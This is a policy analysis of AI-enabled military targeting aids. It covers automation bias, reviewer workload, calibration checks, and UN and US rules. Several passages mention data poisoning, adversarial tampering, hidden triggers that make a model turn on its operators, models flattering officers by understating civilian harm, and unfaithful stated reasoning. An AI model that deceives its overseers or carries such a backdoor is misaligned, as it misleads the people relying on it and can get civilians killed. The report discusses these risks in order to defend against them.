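Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, argues that AI-enabled aids fail in ways that Patriot and Aegis did not. Engineers wrote the rules for those older systems, so they could usually trace an error to the rule that caused it. A machine-learning model learns patterns from examples, and its developers may be unable to explain why it marked one lorry as a missile launcher but not the next.

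| | Rule-based aid | AI-enabled aid |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its behaviour | Rules that engineers wrote | Patterns in training data |
| Tracing an error | Engineers can usually find the rule | Often nobody can say which examples caused it |
| Typical error | A wrong label in a situation the rules did not foresee | A plausible answer, sometimes with a well-written reason |
| Changes | Occasional software releases | Possibly frequent retraining, or a new model |
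| Amount of output | The tracks within range of one unit | As many targets as the data will yield |

A model's accuracy depends heavily on where its training examples came from. Maven's image recognition first learned from pictures of the Middle East, mainly Afghanistan. When the Americans used it to monitor refugee movements after Russia invaded Ukraine, it was of little use, and they had to add satellite pictures of Ukraine to its training data.

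Enemies can exploit this dependence. They might tamper with the training data so that the model consistently mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. They can also alter what the model sees, as researchers did when they stuck tape on a stop sign and an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit sign. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), add that a model could behave normally in tests but act against its operators when a particular trigger appears. Their evidence for such failures comes from experiments with advanced models, not from military use.

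Language models bring a further problem because an officer who asks one for reasons can get several persuasive paragraphs, whereas a Patriot crew saw a symbol with no argument attached. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a model may also give officers the answers they want, such as by understating the expected harm to civilians.

### Whether the older record still applies

In 2017, well before the current generation of AI, Hawley summed up the attitude of some self-driving car enthusiasts as "We're better now, and that old stuff doesn't apply." He agreed that the technology was improving, but he thought many of the lessons from Patriot concerned the people left to supervise the machine, whose job was no easier than before.

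The old cases mostly support him. Engineers could trace the rule that classified the Tornado as a missile, but the crew who fired had never learned the rule, so the label was as unexplained to them as the output of a learned model. Tracing the error helped the board of inquiry months after the two airmen had died.

Plausible errors are not new either. The simulated attack of 1979 was designed to look real, and the GPS receiver near Kandahar displayed valid coordinates for the wrong place. In their 2024 study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn and colleagues give a civilian example, the British Post Office's faulty accounting system, which did not use AI. It led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices, because those in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were thieves than that the software was faulty.

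The older record is therefore good evidence of how people treat a machine that is usually right, but it is less helpful on how to test one. After the Tornado was lost, engineers could narrow the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile and predict the effect. But retraining a model to correct one error may change its answers elsewhere, so testers have to repeat tests it had already passed. The older cases also do not show what happens when 20 people review output that once required 2,000, or whether reviewers catch fewer errors when each recommendation comes with a fluent explanation.

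One advantage of AI decision aids over the older systems is that they can be updated more often. The Army left known faults in Patriot for years, while soldiers who found that Maven worked less well in bad weather could ask its developers for an improvement during the exercises. Frequent updates also fit the views of Hawley, who, like Ding, objects to the waterfall method of development.

Hawley's broader diagnosis still applies to AI decision aids. He describes a "dangerous middle ground" in which automation is too unreliable to leave alone, yet people are poor at stepping in when it fails. Better models will make some tasks reliable enough to leave to automation. But armed forces will also be tempted to automate harder tasks, such as judging what a building is used for, which would then fall into the middle ground.

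### Limits on use

Patriot's automatic mode was reasonable against a salvo of ballistic missiles but dangerous in busy airspace. A learned model also needs limits on when it is used, based on the conditions in which testers have measured its accuracy. A commander might let an aid propose vehicles as targets in open country by day, but not buildings whose use nobody has verified in the past year. A limit on the age of the data might have kept the school at Minab from being proposed as a target, provided that nobody had renewed its entry without checking it.

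Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require suppliers to provide a model card for each system before they win a contract. This standard document would list the system's tests, representative training data, known failures and appropriate uses. A model card for Maven would have shown commanders that it was trained on data from Afghanistan, but someone would still have had to use that information to write an order about Ukraine.

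The group also claims that operators can't reliably recognise in real time when a model is working outside the conditions it was trained on. Its own example suggests this is too strong, because people did notice that Maven was failing in Ukraine. They noticed generally poor performance, though, and a single wrong building among several hundred right ones would not show up that way, so the limit can't depend on the alertness of the analyst who reviews the list. Ordinary rule-based software, which engineers can check line by line, can enforce the limit instead by blocking any entry that is too old or outside the tested region.

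### Confirmation from outside the model

A second source helps only if it doesn't share the first one's likely faults, and shared faults are easy to miss in AI-enabled aids. Two models from different suppliers may have learned from the same images. A language model's summary of a target file adds no evidence, however confident it sounds. The table gives the likely result of four kinds of check.

| Second source | Database entry is out of date | Model misreads a clear picture | Enemy has tampered with the training data |
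|---|---|---|---|
| Another model trained on the same data | No help | May catch it | No help |
| A language model that reviews the written file | Catches it only if the file contains a contradiction | No help | No help |
| An analyst who reads the same file and looks at the picture | Catches it only if something in the file or picture looks wrong | Should catch it | May catch it |
| An analyst with a new picture who has not seen the recommendation | Should catch it | Should catch it | Should catch it |

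The last analyst has the best chance partly because of how the question is worded. Someone asked "Is this a barracks?" will look for signs of a barracks, whereas someone asked "What is this building used for?" may notice the football pitch.

Checking a model's output against an outside source is also the best protection against a hidden trigger that makes the model behave badly, because such a trigger is designed so that ordinary tests won't reveal it. Whoever planted it would have to deceive the outside source as well.

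### Checking the confidence figures

Targeting aids often attach a confidence figure to each recommendation. The figure is useful only if recommendations marked 95 per cent are right about 95 per cent of the time. A unit can test this by comparing a sample of them, say 600, with the truth.

| Confidence shown | Recommendations checked | Right | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 118 | 59% |
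| 80% | 200 | 142 | 71% |
| 95% | 200 | 160 | 80% |

Here the figure is roughly right when it is low but misleading when it is high. This is the worst pattern for overtrust, because reviewers will spend the least time on the recommendations marked 95 per cent. The average can also hide poor accuracy in some regions. If 100 of those 200 came from a region the model had learned from, and 94 of that 100 were right, only 66 of the 100 from elsewhere were right.

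A small test can miss an AI aid's overconfidence. An aid that reports 95 per cent confidence but is right only 80 per cent of the time has about a 7 per cent chance of getting at least 19 out of 20 cases right, a result at least as good as its stated confidence.

The choice of cases to check matters as much as their number. A unit that checks only the targets it struck will learn nothing about the people and buildings the aid wrongly passed over, or the good recommendations that reviewers rejected. The unit also needs evidence from outside the aid of what each person or building was, because a damage report can confirm that a bomb hit a building without establishing that the building was military.

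Explanations are a poor substitute for this kind of record. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want armed forces to keep the model's written reasoning for audits, which would help investigators. They specify that the reasoning should be "faithful", since a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Reviewers may also trust an aid more because it gives reasons, just as the students who learned why their aid might err trusted it more. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs encourage people to verify the output independently. The review also found that explanations that were simplistic or hard to follow could increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little background in AI.

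### Starting again after an update

An update can immediately make a crew's experience out of date. Analysts who have learned that a model confuses tents with vehicles may keep looking for that error after the supplier has fixed it, and miss a new one. Hawley advises first-time users of any automated system to expect a period of debugging in which they find out what it can actually do. With a machine-learning model, each major update begins another such period.

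The way car makers introduce automated features is an example to avoid. According to the CSET study, drivers may receive new features over the air with only written notes, and no exam or certificate. The study also cites research in which people who first used a capable automated system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable. An officer who has found one version of a targeting aid excellent may likewise trust its replacement before anyone has tested it in the field.

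Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations set qualification standards for users and make them requalify where the technology requires it. A full course after every small change would be impractical, so a unit could sort updates by their effect. For example, a change to a menu's colour would need a note, while a change to how the model identifies buildings would need a test that includes familiar and unfamiliar errors.

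Frequent updates also make it harder to gather evidence. At 20 planted faults a month, a crew would take 15 months to face the 300 needed to show an error rate below 1 per cent. During that time, a supplier who replaces the model every month will have changed it fourteen times. Testers can rerun thousands of old cases on the model in a few hours, but they can't test a crew that quickly. For a long operation, it may be better to freeze the version in use and accept only urgent repairs, even if a slightly more accurate model is available.

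### Time to check, and standing to refuse

Suppose an aid produces 1,000 recommendations a day and ten reviewers are always on duty. Together they have 240 hours a day, or 14.4 minutes per recommendation if they take no breaks. That may be long enough to read a file, but an independent check, in which someone obtains a new picture and has another analyst examine it, might take an hour of a reviewer's time. The ten reviewers could then check only 240 recommendations a day. The backlog would grow by 760 a day, so postponing recommendations would soon amount to dropping them.

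The commander's choices are as follows if 50 of the 1,000 are wrong, the hour-long check makes no mistakes, and a 14.4-minute review finds half the errors without rejecting anything correct.

| Choice | Recommendations acted on | Wrong ones among them | Right ones not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on everything | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |
| Review each one for 14.4 minutes | 975 | 25 | 0 |
| Check 240 at random for an hour and act on the rest unchecked | 988 | 38 | 0 |
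| Check the 240 most doubtful, which include 40 of the errors, and act on the rest unchecked | 960 | 10 | 0 |
| Act only on what passes the hour-long check, choosing 240 at random | 228 | 0 | 722 |
| Put 42 reviewers on duty and check everything for an hour | 950 | 0 | 0 |

A short look at everything beats a thorough check of a random 240 if it finds more than 24 per cent of the errors. It may not find that many if most of the errors are in the file the reviewer reads.

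When ten people must clear a whole list of recommendations, their time seems best spent checking the most doubtful ones, but they need to know which ones those are. The aid's own confidence is a weak guide, because a model can be highly confident about an outdated entry. It would be safer to sort the list by facts that don't depend on the model, such as the age of the data and the number of people who would die if the entry were wrong.

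The check in the last row takes 126 people a day on eight-hour shifts, not counting cover for days off. That is still far fewer than the 2,000 used in 2003, so an army that adopts Maven could assign some of the staff it saves to checking. It could also divide the list by urgency, since a building that will still be there next week can wait for the full check and a launcher that is about to fire can't.

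Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage. If three stages each took an hour, ten reviewers could clear 80 targets a day. The proposal therefore implicitly limits the number of strikes. Commanders who accept the proposal but not the limit will get three hasty reviews of each target instead of one.

They also want the armed forces to name one person as accountable for each engagement that involves such an aid. This would help an inquiry find out who decided, but it would not give that person more time, and a similar warning made no significant difference to the pilots in Mosier and Skitka's study.

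Reviewers also need the authority to refuse a recommendation. On the *Gettysburg*, some people apparently knew the jets were friendly but could not stop the captain from firing. A targeting cell could let any reviewer take an entry off the list, and require a commander who wants it back to record the reason. Refusing should take no more paperwork than approving. Reviewers should not have a quota of refusals, because they would reject good recommendations to meet it.

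Americans for Responsible Innovation instead proposes a law giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system kills. Commanders could waive the minimum if they notified Congress, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. Citing a laboratory study of automated driving, among other work, the group claims that people understand almost nothing of a new situation in under three seconds and gain little more understanding after seven. But watching a road is a different task from judging whether a radar track is a missile. The group also argues that Patriot operators with ten seconds could not process and overrule a recommendation, which makes five seconds hard to defend as a useful minimum. The rule would probably exempt Patriot, and it would change nothing for a targeting cell that has 14.4 minutes per entry.

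### Planting errors in exercises

Exercises have to include the errors the aid really makes. For a targeting cell, these could be a school the database lists as a barracks, a slang phrase the software has mistranslated, or a fluent summary that contradicts the original report. Some correct recommendations should also look odd, as in tests of air-defence crews.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose stress-testing AI systems in simulated "military ranges", including under time pressure, mainly to find out how the model behaves. To test the reviewers as well, the exercise must give them a normal day's volume of files, because an analyst who has ten files and time to spare will notice things they would miss in the 300th file of a shift.

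Planted errors can also get into the live system, as NORAD's test data did in 1979, and a false target on a real strike list could kill people before anyone recognised it. The exercise should therefore run on a copy of the system with no connection to the weapons. Reviewers will then know they are being tested, and will probably be somewhat more careful than usual. Spacing the errors widely will reduce this effect, but the results will still overstate how well the team normally performs.

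### The cost of too much caution

These safeguards all take time or people, and there is a serious case for adopting AI faster. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants tighter rules, accepts most of it. Modern forces collect more data than people can read. Commanders can act first if they understand a battle sooner than the enemy does. A drone that can work without a radio link remains useful when the enemy jams it, and uncrewed systems can keep soldiers out of danger. The group worries that AI is most useful under jamming and time pressure, when a person is least able to correct it.

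Rejecting an aid's good advice can be deadly for a missile crew under mass attack and can also harm civilians. If an aid correctly flags that a supposed barracks now has a playground and a tired analyst dismisses the alert, the result is the same as if the analyst had trusted a wrong recommendation to strike.

A force can partly avoid the dilemma by treating warnings against a strike differently from recommendations to attack. A false warning that a target may be civilian usually only delays the strike, so one alert could be enough to suspend it, while a recommendation to attack would still need independent confirmation. Analysts may come to read the lack of an alert as clearance, as some staff at Central Command reportedly did with Maven, so they would need to know exactly what the software checks.

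Supporters of faster adoption also argue that an aid need only make fewer mistakes than people do. Whether a lower error rate is enough depends on how many strikes the aid makes possible. Suppose planners working by hand choose 100 targets a day and get 10 wrong, and an aid halves their error rate to 5 per cent. Wrong strikes fall to five a day if the planners still choose 100 targets, but rise to 50 if they choose 1,000. The faster campaign could still be less harmful if it ended the war much sooner, but a test of the software's accuracy can't establish whether it would.

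### What current rules ask

The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI is the broadest of the current texts. Its training provision, which Kahn and colleagues quote in the West Point study, covers decision aids as well as weapons. It applies both to users and to those who approve the use of military AI, including commanders who see only a summary. But the declaration is not legally binding, and the provision sets no standard for the training.

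The United Nations text is more detailed and narrower. It comes from the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), which met under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A provisional version of May 2025 called for states to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. By December, the wording in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) was "prevent and mitigate", a change that Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* also records. The revision dropped "detect", the only word that implied measuring the problem, although "prevent" sounds more ambitious.

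The December draft also asks for several of the older safeguards:

- limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements
- realistic simulations, and training for operators and their commanders
- a legal review of any change that significantly affects how the system selects targets
- interfaces that people can understand

It contains nothing on how much time a reviewer should have or on confirmation from a second source. More importantly, it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Maven and Lavender fall outside that definition because their recommendations go to a person for approval.

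The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to their chairman in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Another United Nations transcript, apparently from the last round of talks, records a delegation praising the draft's provisions on automation bias, reliability, predictability and traceability. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version has no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. The missing references dealt most directly with what makes a learned system different from a rule-based one.

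States also disagree about how much the text binds them. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards. In Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), campaigners asked for the section containing the automation-bias clause to become legally binding.

The treaty's review conference in November postponed the question. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that countries gave experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. ThePrint reported in March that the Americans and Russians argue existing law is enough.

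Britain's statement at the preparatory meeting was mostly about procedure. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate that could win broad support and draw on legal, military and technical expertise. The delegate did not mention automation bias or decision aids.

American policy has a similar gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not the aids that propose targets for people to approve. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to these aids and give them the same legal review that a means of warfare receives. They also report that the defence act for 2026 provides for a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and they urge the Pentagon to fund more testing before that standard is ready. Meanwhile, according to Americans for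 Responsible Innovation, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for adoption at "wartime speed".

CSET's remaining recommendation is that armed forces review their policies regularly and change them when the technology changes. The Army's experience with Patriot shows why. It came to trust the system when using it against Scuds, and kept that trust in a later war when the sky was crowded with aircraft. An order on how to use an AI-enabled aid could name the model version it covers and lapse when the supplier replaces that version.
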